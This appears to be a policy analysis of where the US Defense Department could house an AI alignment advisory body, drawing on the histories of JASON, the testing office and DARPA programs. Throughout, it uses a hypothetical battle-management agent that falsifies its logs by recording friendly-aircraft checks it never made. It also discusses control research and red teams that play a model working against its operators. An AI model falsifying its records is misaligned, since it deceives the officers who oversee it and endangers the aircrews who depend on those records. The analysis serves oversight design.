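Grok arrived on GenAI.mil so late that a quarterly committee could have met twice during the delay, but the gap between meetings would still matter for any model that arrived on time. The co-chairs could shorten the gap by meeting more often, because Congress set only a minimum frequency. It would be simpler to let the advisers take urgent findings directly to the Deputy Secretary between meetings. The committee would then be useful mainly for general policy, such as a rule that every battle-management agent must have an independent monitor.

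### The dismissals of 2021 and 2025

Access to the Secretary has not given outside advisers much job security. Two Secretaries, serving presidents of different parties, each dismissed many of them early in a new administration.

In the last two months of the first Trump administration, acting Secretary Christopher Miller removed longtime members from several boards and replaced many of them with Trump loyalists, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Secretary Lloyd Austin responded on January 30, 2021, by suspending the work of all the department's advisory committees and ending the service of all members appointed by a Secretary, effective by February 16. Hundreds of people lost their seats, including more than 30 of Miller's replacements, among them former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. In total, 31 boards were emptied and 42 were put under review, according to a press digest from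 the National Security Archive. An official defended ending every term at once as "equitable, fair, and uniformly consistent", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Austin Slashes Hundreds of Volunteer Advisory Positions*.

Congress did not quickly defend the advisers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Austin in March 2021 that she strongly supported the decision (Office of Senator Warren, 2021).

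In 2025 the process took about six weeks. Hegseth's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, paused the boards on March 7 for a 45-day review (Bertuca, *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards*, 2025). On April 23 Hegseth ended the service of all members of the committees under review, writing that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes," and gave the sponsoring offices two days to notify the members (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). A department statement added that the change would help it use its resources efficiently (Druker, *Hegseth dismisses Pentagon advisory committees*, 2025).

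The Intercept (2025) noted, as another possible reason for the order, that a staff member fired by Hegseth had just criticized the Defense Policy Board, the Secretary's panel of outside policy advisers, in an interview with Tucker Carlson. The criticism may have influenced the decision. But the review had started weeks earlier, and its 45 days ran out on April 21, two days before the order, so the official explanation fits the timing at least as well.

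These episodes are weak evidence against the Secretary's office in particular, because both orders covered boards across the department. The 2021 order even covered the committee on Arlington National Cemetery, which the Army sponsors. An alignment panel appointed by the Secretary would have been equally exposed at DARPA. The episodes do show that an adviser's security depends on who makes the appointment. *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) explains that Hegseth's 2025 order did not apply to boards whose members the president or Congress appoints.

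A law can require a committee to exist without protecting its members from removal. The attachment to Austin's memo (Department of Defense 2021) lists the Arlington committee as "non-discretionary", meaning that a law or a president requires it to exist. But the Secretary had appointed its members, and they had to leave along with those of the other committees. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board has even less protection, since a Secretary created it at his own discretion.

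Losing its members could delay an alignment body's work. New members would need clearances and then access to each system, and a model that the old members had been studying might be in wide use before the new ones could examine it. Congress could reduce this risk by appointing some members itself and staggering their terms. Even without a purge, a Secretary who dislikes an adviser's findings can let the adviser's term expire, because members of boards that the department appoints usually serve one-year terms, with up to three renewals.

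Austin's memo required committees to work from written terms of reference unless a law or presidential directive provided otherwise. Under that rule, advisers could look into a suspicious AI agent on their own initiative only if their existing terms were broad enough to cover it. The Deputy Secretary could solve this by issuing standing terms that allow the body to examine any AI agent on a classified network.

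### The cuts to the testing office

The department's closest equivalent to an alignment body is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions and reports on whether they work. Congress created it in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, and the Senate voted for it 91 to 5. Its director reports to both the Secretary and Congress. The office has the senior position that advocates of the Secretary's office want for alignment advisers, and a legal basis that most advisers lack.

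On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In a memo quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems. He expected to save $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal, ready and efficient.

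The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for authorized civilian positions show a deep cut and a partial recovery:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
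| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The whole office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The difference from the 89 in the table is probably due to two directorates that the reorganization eliminated, one of which handled emerging technologies. But cyber assessment has regained nearly all its positions, so the department did protect some technical work.

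The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staffing does not explain the whole drop, because some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff, whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, told GAO that they had more programs than before, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News noted that GAO had not identified any weapon that reached troops with a hidden defect, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

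Three less visible losses would be serious for an alignment body. Hegseth ended the office's contractor support, which included the nonprofit institute that stored its test data, and the staff lost access to that data for about two months. The office also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. More junior staff replaced its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. In the August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two armed services committees cited GAO's finding that the senior posts had put the office on more equal terms with the military leaders of weapons programs.

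An alignment expert would face the same disadvantage. If a mid-level civilian tells an Air Force general that an AI agent has falsified its records, the general may feel free to wait until someone more senior calls.

Some defense officials were less worried about the cuts. A former senior official told Defense One that the military services do the first round of testing themselves and care more about fielding safe AI than a Pentagon office would (Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*). Another argued that the department was right to remove waste and duplication from testing, but was "probably implementing it in the dumbest way possible". The first argument is reasonable for a faulty engine, which the service's own pilots will notice, but weaker for the test-case agent, because the service's testers see the same clean log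 as the officers and have a fielding date to meet.

The testing office would probably not catch the false entries either. Many new systems go through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some traditional steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and a battle-management agent in rapid development could easily be among the other 95 or so.

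In the defense law for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legally required work. The lawmakers who wrote in August said the department was not meeting this requirement and had never supplied an analysis to justify the cuts. They also complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. They asked for answers by August 26.

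The testing office still exists, and its director still has a legal right to report to Congress. The order to eliminate "non-statutory" functions is therefore a useful guide to what a Secretary can remove. If an alignment body's mandate came only from a charter, all of its functions would be non-statutory. To protect the body better than the testing office was protected, Congress would need to specify a minimum number of staff, direct access to system logs, and secure rooms of its own.

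### The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles

Outside advisers have changed the department's AI policy from this level at least once. The Defense Innovation Board, which the department set up in 2016, brought in technology and business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The board had no power to make decisions, but it proposed ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020.

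The principles require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two of these apply directly to the test case and give an alignment adviser a good official statement of the problem. Traceability means that the people responsible for a system can understand and audit how it works, which they cannot do if its records are false. Governability means that they can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

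The board succeeded in favorable circumstances. The department's leaders had asked for the principles, which described how future systems should behave and did not delay any particular program. A warning about the test-case agent would be unrequested and would delay a named project by four months.

Defense One noted that Hegseth did not mention the principles in the January 2026 strategy. A few weeks earlier, however, Congress had required the department's new framework for assessing AI models to cover compliance with its ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The board no longer exists as a separate body. Its principles now have a stronger legal basis than when a Secretary adopted them, although the department still has to write and apply the framework.

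### The test case in the Secretary's office

Suppose the Deputy Secretary charters the alignment body, funds it from the office's own budget, and gives it standing permission to examine agents on classified networks. An expert on its staff decides to look at the battle-management exercise.

The logs should be easier to get from the Secretary's office than from any other host, because the headquarters that ran the exercise could not easily refuse a request in the Deputy Secretary's name. But the expert would first have to know that the exercise was worth examining, and the monthly reports on the pace-setting projects would not help much because they measure speed. The body would therefore need its own contacts in the commands or a list of every agent in use.

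The expert finds the false entries and reports them first to the Deputy Secretary's staff, who decide whether the report deserves the Deputy Secretary's time. A warning is most likely to stall at this step, because the staff also handle budgets, weapons programs and, in 2026, a war with Iran, and a report about a log file in one exercise would not look urgent. If they sent it to the AI Futures Steering Committee, it could wait up to three months for a meeting. The expert should therefore begin the report with the danger to friendly aircraft and describe the log afterward.

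If the report does reach the Deputy Secretary, one order can settle the matter, regardless of whether the agent belongs to the Air Force or the CDAO. The Deputy Secretary could also choose a compromise between accepting and rejecting the full four-month delay, such as fielding the agent on time, requiring officers to check for friendly aircraft by other means until the monitor is ready, and finishing the retraining later. The agent would lose some of its speed, but the officers would no longer depend on a false record. Program managers might accept that compromise from the Deputy Secretary even if they would have ignored it from an outside adviser.

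If the Deputy Secretary refuses, the advisers can turn only to the Secretary within the department. They could also report to Congress, but only if the law gave them that right, as it does for the director of operational testing.

Representative Valerie Foushee proposed a stricter rule in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would require the Secretary to review the risk of losing control of advanced AI and report to Congress within 180 days. The department could not spend money on any advanced system that the Secretary had found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. A separate clause would ban systems that can "materially deceive those responsible for" their control without human authorization. The test-case agent might well fall under that ban, as might many current models, since the clause covers what a system can do as well as what it has done.

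A rule this strict could make the advisers' work harder. An official who can respond to a warning with a four-month repair has some reason to accept it, but one who might have to give up the agent altogether would have a strong reason to dispute the finding or keep it out of writing. Officials would have less reason to hide a warning if they could reject it and only had to report that to Congress.

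## Placing the body under the research and engineering undersecretary

In the Deputy Secretary's office, a report about a log file would compete for attention with budgets and a war. One level down, the undersecretary for research and engineering works on technology full time and has engineers who could check the expert's finding. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes the undersecretary as the Secretary's principal adviser on research and technology development. The undersecretary also supervises experimentation and developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. The office is therefore better placed than the operational testers to notice a fault in an agent that one headquarters is still trying out.

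AI is also one of the office's declared priorities. Michael (2026) told Congress that a long list of critical technologies had spread the department's effort too thinly, and he cut the list to six, including applied AI. The undersecretary must name a senior official to coordinate research on each critical technology, so an alignment body here would have an obvious counterpart. The undersecretary is also chief technical adviser to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews what new systems must be able to do. Through that council, the alignment body could propose that every battle-management agent keep records that a separate program can check.

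Michael supervises DARPA and the CDAO, so he could ask one to develop such a monitor and tell the other to install it on Maven. He has much less power over the Army, Navy and Air Force. GAO found that his office has little influence on their budgets because it lacks the authority to certify them, meaning to formally judge whether they fund the department's priorities. Congress had earlier removed the office's authority to supervise how the department allocates research money. If the Air Force left the monitor out of its budget, Michael could object but could not send the budget back. GAO asked Congress to consider giving the office the power to certify the services' budgets.

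### The Science, Technology and Innovation Board

Outside scientists already have a place in this office. On January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). In the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), officials blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delaying results. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon to Form Science, Technology & Innovation Board Through DIB-DSB Merger*, quoted Michael as saying the new board would help ideas "move quickly from concept to the field".

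According to Aerospace America, the two old boards worked differently. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, had up to 40 members, mostly technical experts, who wrote detailed studies of specific subjects. The Defense Innovation Board had up to 20, mostly from business, and gave broader advice. Alignment work needs the Defense Science Board's detailed technical approach because it requires reading logs. Will Roper, a former Air Force acquisition chief who served on the innovation board, told the magazine that such boards can be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger", depending on the members' effort and on whether the department's leaders want the advice.

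The Department of War's *Charter* (2026), filed on February 25, sets the STIB's rules. The board reports to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary "through" the undersecretary, who may act on its advice. It works only on written tasks from one of those three officials, and it does not advise on individual procurements. The department expects to spend about $7.1 million a year on it, with the equivalent of three full-time staff. The charter lapses after two years unless the department renews it. A Senate bill would write the board into law, but Aerospace America reported in August that it had stalled after a failed vote.

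The Science, Technology and Innovation Board says on its website that its audience also includes the other undersecretaries and the Chairman and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None of these officials can assign the board a task, so a combatant commander worried about an AI agent would have to persuade one of the three officials who can.

The board has 33 members, whom the Department of War named in two rounds. They include Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman, both former directors of DARPA, and Christopher Miller, the former acting Secretary whose appointees to advisory boards lost their seats in 2021. Defense One reported that the board includes private-sector experts in advanced neural networks, so it would already have some AI expertise. A former senior official told the same outlet that the board should look at "all aspects of AI", including ethics. The chair, Milan Nikolich,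 was director of research and technology in the undersecretary's office from its creation in 2018, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Milan (Mitch) Nikolich* (2026). That experience should help him get the staff's attention, but he is less of an outsider than a chair from a university would be.

When the merger was announced, nobody would tell Defense One whether the board would meet in public. The board closed its first meeting, held in May in Huntsville, Alabama, because Michael determined that the classified material was too intertwined with the rest to discuss separately, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The department also announced a closed meeting for July. Advisers examining a classified AI agent would need this privacy too, but outsiders would then learn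 of their warnings only if the department chose to publish them.

The board has not publicly begun a study on AI. Its first two tasks concern the status of a missile test range on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and the way the department delivers software. The website lists generative AI among recent subjects, but the board did not meet until May, so the listing probably refers to work by the older boards. Michael's office did not answer Aerospace America's questions about the board's activities.

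### A subcommittee on alignment

The STIB has two permanent subcommittees. The Subcommittee on Strategic Options looks for ways to keep the United States militarily dominant at a lower cost. The Subcommittee on National Security Innovation advises on emerging technologies and on what the department can learn from commercial companies. Michael could already ask the innovation subcommittee to study alignment, but most of its remit is about adopting new technology well.

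He could also create a third subcommittee by written order, without going to Congress. It could have up to 15 members, including people who do not sit on the main board, so the department could recruit alignment researchers for it. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to approve each member.

Under the charter, however, a subcommittee may report only to the full board. Its members may not give an update, even orally, to anyone else in the government. The board then deliberates, votes and reports through the undersecretary. Michael or his staff would therefore have a say at almost every step:

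| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choosing candidates | The undersecretary, in consultation with the Secretary's White House liaison; the Secretary or Deputy Secretary appoints |
| Writing the questions | The undersecretary, the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary |
| Setting the agenda | The government official assigned to the board, who must attend every meeting |
| Closing a meeting | The undersecretary, after consulting the department's lawyers |
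| Distributing the final report | Usually the undersecretary |

The Department of War's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) sets out the procedure for choosing candidates and allows the department to change the membership to suit the work it assigns. The department could therefore bring in alignment experts for one study and reduce their number for the next.

Three officials can formally write the questions, but according to the board's website, the undersecretary directs the topics. The wording of a question can determine much of the answer. Officials once asked the Defense Innovation Board how to align incentives so that the department would adopt technology faster. In the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* for that study, they wrote that people needed to take prudent risks and be "comfortable with failure". A member could still have raised safety in reply, but only as a qualification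 to advice about speed.

Congress could also choose the subject by requiring a study of alignment in legislation, as it did with both of the STIB's first tasks. Lawmakers would get an answer to their question, which is useful for policy but does not help with a fault that nobody knows about yet.

The other difficulty is that studies are slow. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board estimates in an unfinished guide for members that a study can take a few months but more typically takes a year, often followed by several months of briefings. Members who want to read classified documents must ask at least 30 days ahead, and can read them only just before or after a related meeting. Usually only the chair and the study leaders get access to the most restricted programs. The guide's section on registering a dissenting opinion contained only a staff note that the text was still missing. This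 may be only because the office is new, but an alignment expert whom the board had outvoted would need to know the procedure.

A subcommittee would suit a question such as how the department should check the records that AI agents keep of their own work, because the answer would apply to many programs and still be useful after a year. A subcommittee would be a poor way to catch a problem with one agent before its fielding date.

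### JASON after 2019

JASON's history is the closest evidence of how this office has treated independent scientists. After the group fell out with DARPA in 2002, earlier research offices in the department sponsored it until the undersecretary's office was created in 2018 and inherited the contract. According to an official quoted by FAS, the department began arranging a new five-year contract in November 2018, solicited bids and planned to announce a winner in mid-March 2019. On March 28, two days before the old contract was due to expire, it canceled the competition. It instead offered a contract for a single study, which did not let other agencies order studies of their own as the previous arrangement had.

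The decision to end the Jason contract became public on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked about it at a hearing. The undersecretary's office refused to discuss it with FAS. According to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), a spokesperson then said that the office's needs had changed, that it required only one study, and that the change made "the most economic sense". The saving was small, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 18* put the contract's value in fiscal year 2017 at about $6 million, including work for other agencies.

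Government officials told Inside Defense that the contract ended because Mike Griffin, then the undersecretary, thought the group was no longer worth funding and that the department could get independent analysis elsewhere. Steven Aftergood of FAS suspected that JASON's bluntness had something to do with it. "They were offering the opposite of cheerleading," he said in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. Nobody has produced evidence that a particular unwelcome study caused the decision. A former intelligence official told Defense News that the one JASON study they had come across "didn't really represent reality", and saw no sinister motive in the cancellation.

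An alignment body would be even more exposed to a judgment like Griffin's, because its best work would be preventing accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to show to an official looking for something to cut.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, helped JASON because it had studies under way. On April 25 it offered JASON a temporary eight-month contract starting in June, Physics World reported. It later extended the $5 million contract for up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*, while the Pentagon worked to restore its own arrangement.

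On May 3, members of both parties in both houses of Congress wrote to the department, warning that the cancellation would deprive national security agencies of "sober and sound advice" and asking for a permanent home for the group. Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, commented that it would be pointless to force the research and engineering office to keep sponsoring work it did not care about. Lawmakers seem to have reached a similar view. In the defense law for fiscal year 2020, they ordered the department to make an arrangement with JASON and expected the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment to manage it, according to FAS (2019).

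Congress also told the department to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis", including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats". The department then requested no money for the group in the next budget, as FAS reported, and the House had to add the $3 million for overhead. A law creating an alignment body would therefore need to include a budget as well as an order to consult it.

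JASON is still working in 2026 and has about 70 members. The department awarded MITRE a new contract for the group in 2021, with a ceiling of about $47 million. The department's announcement, reproduced by HigherGov, names the acquisition undersecretary as the customer, but HigherGov's database lists the contract under research and engineering, so it is not certain which office now sponsors the group. The contract's example subjects include space systems and aging plutonium but not AI, though loss of control of AI would be an obvious candidate for an "existential" threat.

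By March 2026 the contract had almost reached its ceiling, and the department decided to raise it, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). The department also placed a one-year order, running until the end of February 2027, for about $7 million of management support (HigherGov 2026). That is close to the STIB's annual budget, though each JASON study costs extra. In May the department began looking for an organization to take over when MITRE's contract expired on August 27 (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). It does not seem to have announced a successor by early December.

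This record is better than the events of 2019 suggest. The department under Hegseth emptied its appointed boards in 2025 but has kept paying for JASON, whose members it does not choose. JASON also has facilities that an alignment body would need. In Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the department requires the next contractor to run a secure facility and manage clearances for the most restricted programs. But JASON's members are mostly academics who do their main work together in the summer, and someone has to watch the agents in use all year.

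### The same official for speed and for warnings

Michael is accountable for how quickly the department adopts AI. He receives the monthly reports on the pace-setting projects, supervises the CDAO and is responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, which GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* describes as a "SWAT team" within his office. If the alignment advisers reported to him, he would also be the first to decide what to do about a warning that slowed adoption.

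Even a conscientious official would face this conflict, because he would feel the effects of a delay sooner and more surely than those of a fault. If Michael accepted the four-month repair in the test case, the project would miss its date, and the delay would show up in about four monthly reports that the Deputy Secretary also reads. If he fielded the agent on time, the false entries might do no harm for a year or more. If they did cause an accident, investigators might blame the data feed or the officer who approved the target.

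This tolerance for risk is not unique to Michael. According to GAO, the lawmakers who negotiated the law creating the office expected it to take risks and to have "the latitude to fail". That makes sense for a research office, where a failed prototype costs money but teaches engineers something. The same attitude is more dangerous in an office that also fields systems, where a failure can kill people.

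A good reply to these objections is that one accountable official can fix a fault faster than a distant committee. Michael could order a change to Maven the day he read the advisers' report, while the AI Futures Steering Committee need meet only once a quarter. He also has his own reasons to want bad news early, because he would have to explain to Congress if an agent he had promoted endangered American pilots. Program managers might speak more frankly to his advisers than to outside inspectors, because they could hope to solve the problem quietly. Advisers separated from the person who runs the programs could be independent but have their advice ignored.

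This argument is convincing for faults that engineers can repair before the deadline, of which there are probably many. Michael gains by fixing them and loses almost nothing. The argument is much weaker when a repair takes months, because his two responsibilities conflict. It also assumes that he owns the system. If the Air Force bought the agent, he would not control the repair or take most of the blame for an accident.

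A few rules could keep the speed while limiting the conflict. The advisers could send every serious finding to the Deputy Secretary and Michael at the same time, so that Michael could fix the problem first but could not hold the report. The rules could also require him to explain in writing why he rejected a finding. The department's Inspector General could check what happened to each one. The office already does this kind of work. In June, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) opened a review of earlier AI recommendations, with Michael as the first addressee. However, Defense One reported that the department had significantly cut the Inspector General's staff.

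### The test case under the undersecretary

Suppose Michael hires a few cleared alignment experts into a small unit of his own office and lets them examine any agent on a classified network. If one of them asks for the logs of the battle-management exercise, the headquarters would find it hard to refuse, because the CDAO can request the data on the unit's behalf and Michael would hear of any refusal.

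The expert finds the false entries and takes them to the office's developmental testers, who deliberately cut the data feed and watch the agent mark the check as complete again. A program manager will find this repeatable test result harder to dismiss than one odd line in a log. The Deputy Secretary's staff could not have run the test themselves. Michael reads the report within days and already knows what an independent monitor is.

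If the agent runs on Maven, he can act at once. Because he also answers for the schedule, he would probably keep to it by fielding the agent, having officers check for friendly aircraft themselves, and adding the monitor later. That is a reasonable compromise if the officers do check. Someone would have to make sure the monitor was still added after the project had reported success, and the monthly reports would not prompt anyone to ask about it.

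If the agent belongs to the Air Force, Michael can warn the service's acquisition executive but cannot stop the Air Force from fielding it. Yet his Barrier Removal Board could waive the requirement for a monitor if the Air Force had imposed it, so he has more power to remove a safeguard from an Air Force program than to add one.

If Michael rejects a finding, the experts have no one else to go to unless their charter lets them approach the Deputy Secretary. If Michael wrote the charter, he could later remove that provision.

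An STIB subcommittee would handle the case worse. Its members would need a written task before they could look at the exercise, and even a quick study would take a few months, about as long as the repair. Michael's staff could also object that a recommendation about one agent counts as advice on an individual procurement, which the charter prohibits. A member who believed friendly aircraft were at risk could not warn the Air Force until the full board had voted.

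JASON would have one advantage over both, because another agency could order the study even if Michael did not want it, as the nuclear agency did when this office withdrew in 2019. The scientists would still need the exercise logs, which the department controls.

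## Placing the body at DARPA

The best reason to put the body at DARPA is that the agency's director would not miss a fielding date by accepting an unwelcome report. DARPA funds research and prototypes, and other offices buy and operate the finished systems. An alignment adviser there would also work among people who study when and why AI systems fail.

DARPA has also been franker about military AI than an office that fields it would probably be. Its *SABER*, the public summary of a program on attacks against battlefield AI, acknowledges that the security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown".

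DARPA could recruit from universities easily. In June 2026 it asked them what they could contribute to research on understanding and controlling AI, and received nearly 130 responses. CNAS had already recommended that DARPA and other federal research agencies fund alignment work that AI companies neglect. Companies competing for market share find it hard to divert scarce staff and computing power to problems that may arise later. This is a good reason to do alignment research at DARPA, but an advisory body would also need other offices to use its findings before fielding a system.

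DARPA also has a stake in military AI. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an Air Force F-16 in tests, as part of a joint effort to develop combat AI faster. An adviser who found a fault in that agent would be criticizing colleagues. But those colleagues would have less to lose by admitting the fault than the managers of a finished weapon would, because failed tests are normal in research.

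### Temporary programs and a permanent job

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. Each manager picks a hard problem, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it, and pays outside teams to work on it. A typical program also lasts a few years. At the end, DARPA looks for a military service, another agency or a company to adopt the results, a step the department calls transition.

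DARPA can start work quickly. In a 2007 interview with DARPA, its director, Tony Tether, recalled that Total Information Awareness, a program to find signs of terrorist plots in scattered data, began within about a week of the September 11 attacks. A former DARPA employee had suggested the idea, and the undersecretary who then oversaw the agency approved it after a briefing. An alignment unit could start just as fast if the director wanted one, but it could also be short-lived. Tether said that the data program nearly got him fired, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003.

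Looking for faulty agents does not fit easily into a DARPA program. A program manager has to answer a question by a set date, but the advisers would never finish because companies will keep releasing new models. They would often have nothing to hand over when the program ended, because a finding about one agent may be useful only to the office that runs it. A body that lasted ten years would also outlast two or three program managers, and each new manager might prefer to spend the money on something else.

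The director could avoid this by keeping the body in the front office, outside any program. But directors change too, and they run the agency differently. Tether said his predecessor had left the technical offices largely in control of their own budgets. Tether took that control back after arriving in 2001, and some office directors left. Computing researchers, who had been among DARPA's main beneficiaries, protested loudly against the changes of those years, according to *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, a scholarly study of the agency. A new director could therefore put the body's budget and independence in doubt.

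### JASON's break with DARPA in 2002

DARPA did support one permanent advisory group, JASON, for about four decades. A few physicists launched it at Los Alamos in December 1959, and by 2002 it had 40 to 50 members. Puzzanghera (2002), in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*, reported that members spent six to eight weeks together each summer in La Jolla, California, and produced 20 to 30 studies a year, most of them classified. Some were influential. In 1995 JASON concluded that the country did not need low-yield nuclear tests to maintain its weapons, and President Clinton declared support for a comprehensive test ban shortly afterward.

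Late in 2001, DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer from the Washington area. JASON had always selected its own members. It required a distinguished research record, a tenured post at a research university and free summers, and it decided that the three nominees did not qualify. DARPA then withdrew its funding of $1.5 million a year.

DARPA and JASON gave different explanations. A DARPA spokesperson told Puzzanghera that defense technology had moved toward computing since the Cold War and that JASON had chosen to stay with physics. JASON members replied that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in fields other than physics, and that the group had written ten reports on biological subjects between 1997 and 2001. DARPA's complaint was about computing, and neither figure shows how much expertise JASON had in it.

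Several members suspected another motive, telling Physics Today that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda (*JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract*, 2002). Congressional staff said that many people on Capitol Hill thought the agency had acted for political reasons. JASON's findings did conflict with the Bush administration's position on missile defense and on the possible need to resume nuclear testing. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and Tether declined to comment. He was taking control of budgets throughout the agency and might have clashed with JASON even if he had liked its findings.

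Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, asked congressional leaders to restore the money. In a letter reproduced in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), he argued that choosing its own members kept JASON from feeling any obligation to the department. An alignment body would need the same protection, but JASON's membership rules would suit it badly. Many leading alignment researchers work for AI companies, so a body that admitted only professors would exclude them. DARPA could reasonably decide what kinds of expertise the body must include and let the members choose the individuals.

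JASON survived because it found a new sponsor within the department, the office that oversaw DARPA. On May 10, 2002, JASON signed a $3.3 million contract running to the end of the year, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). Its chair, the physicist Steven Koonin, told Puzzanghera that the funding gap had already delayed important projects, some related to counterterrorism. In 2019 the successor to that office dropped JASON too.

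The break also shows how little protection a small advisory group has inside a research budget. The department's February *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002) still lists JASON as one project in a DARPA budget line for computing and communications technology. DARPA could end its support without closing an office or asking Congress to change a law. An alignment body in a similar budget line would be just as easy to cancel unless Congress set aside money for it.

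### DARPA's research closest to alignment

Alignment advisers at DARPA would have useful colleagues in at least three programs, although none focuses mainly on whether an AI system pursues its intended objective.

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) is the most mathematical of these programs. Researchers usually evaluate AI with quizzes like those given to people, but a model may answer differently when a question is reworded, according to DARPA's *AIQ*. The program's teams are testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when a capability will appear and when it will not, first for single problems and then for whole classes of problems. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and test the teams' work, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Such a guarantee would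 help an adviser only if it covered the model's records as well as its answers, because the test-case agent may propose targets well while still recording checks it never made.

DARPA's SABER program is assembling a model red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its targets are autonomous ground and air vehicles that the forces could deploy within one to three years. The program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for such weaknesses. His team is concerned with enemies who poison training data or confuse a sensor, whereas the test-case agent fails without any enemy involved. But CNAS notes that many of the same tools detect both problems. It also recommends exercises in which a red team plays an AI model working against its own operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch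 it. The SABER team could probably learn to run such exercises faster than a new group.

The ethics program, ASIMOV, deals with autonomous weapons. Its researchers are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a system is to carry it out, as DARPA's *ASIMOV* explains. They do this by breaking ethical values into parts they can test. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. These benchmarks could show that an agent follows the rules of war in the situations testers give it. They would not necessarily reveal that the agent had invented the information behind a decision, so an alignment adviser would still have to check its logs.

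### AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked DARPA for research closer to alignment. According to Breaking Defense, the plan warned that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model risky to use where lives are at stake. The plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control, and robustness against attack.

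DARPA and the National Science Foundation created AI Forge, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI models. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The resulting agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), came out in June and contains 15 research challenges.

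The agenda defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is much closer to the technical sense of alignment than the CDAO's definition. It also names two ways a model can come to pursue the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people want, as with the logistics model that the Army scores on reported shortages. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that works in training but fails in new conditions, as with the agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin.

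Four of the challenges correspond closely to difficulties in the test case:

| Difficulty in the test case | Research challenge | What DARPA wants teams to develop |
|---|---|---|
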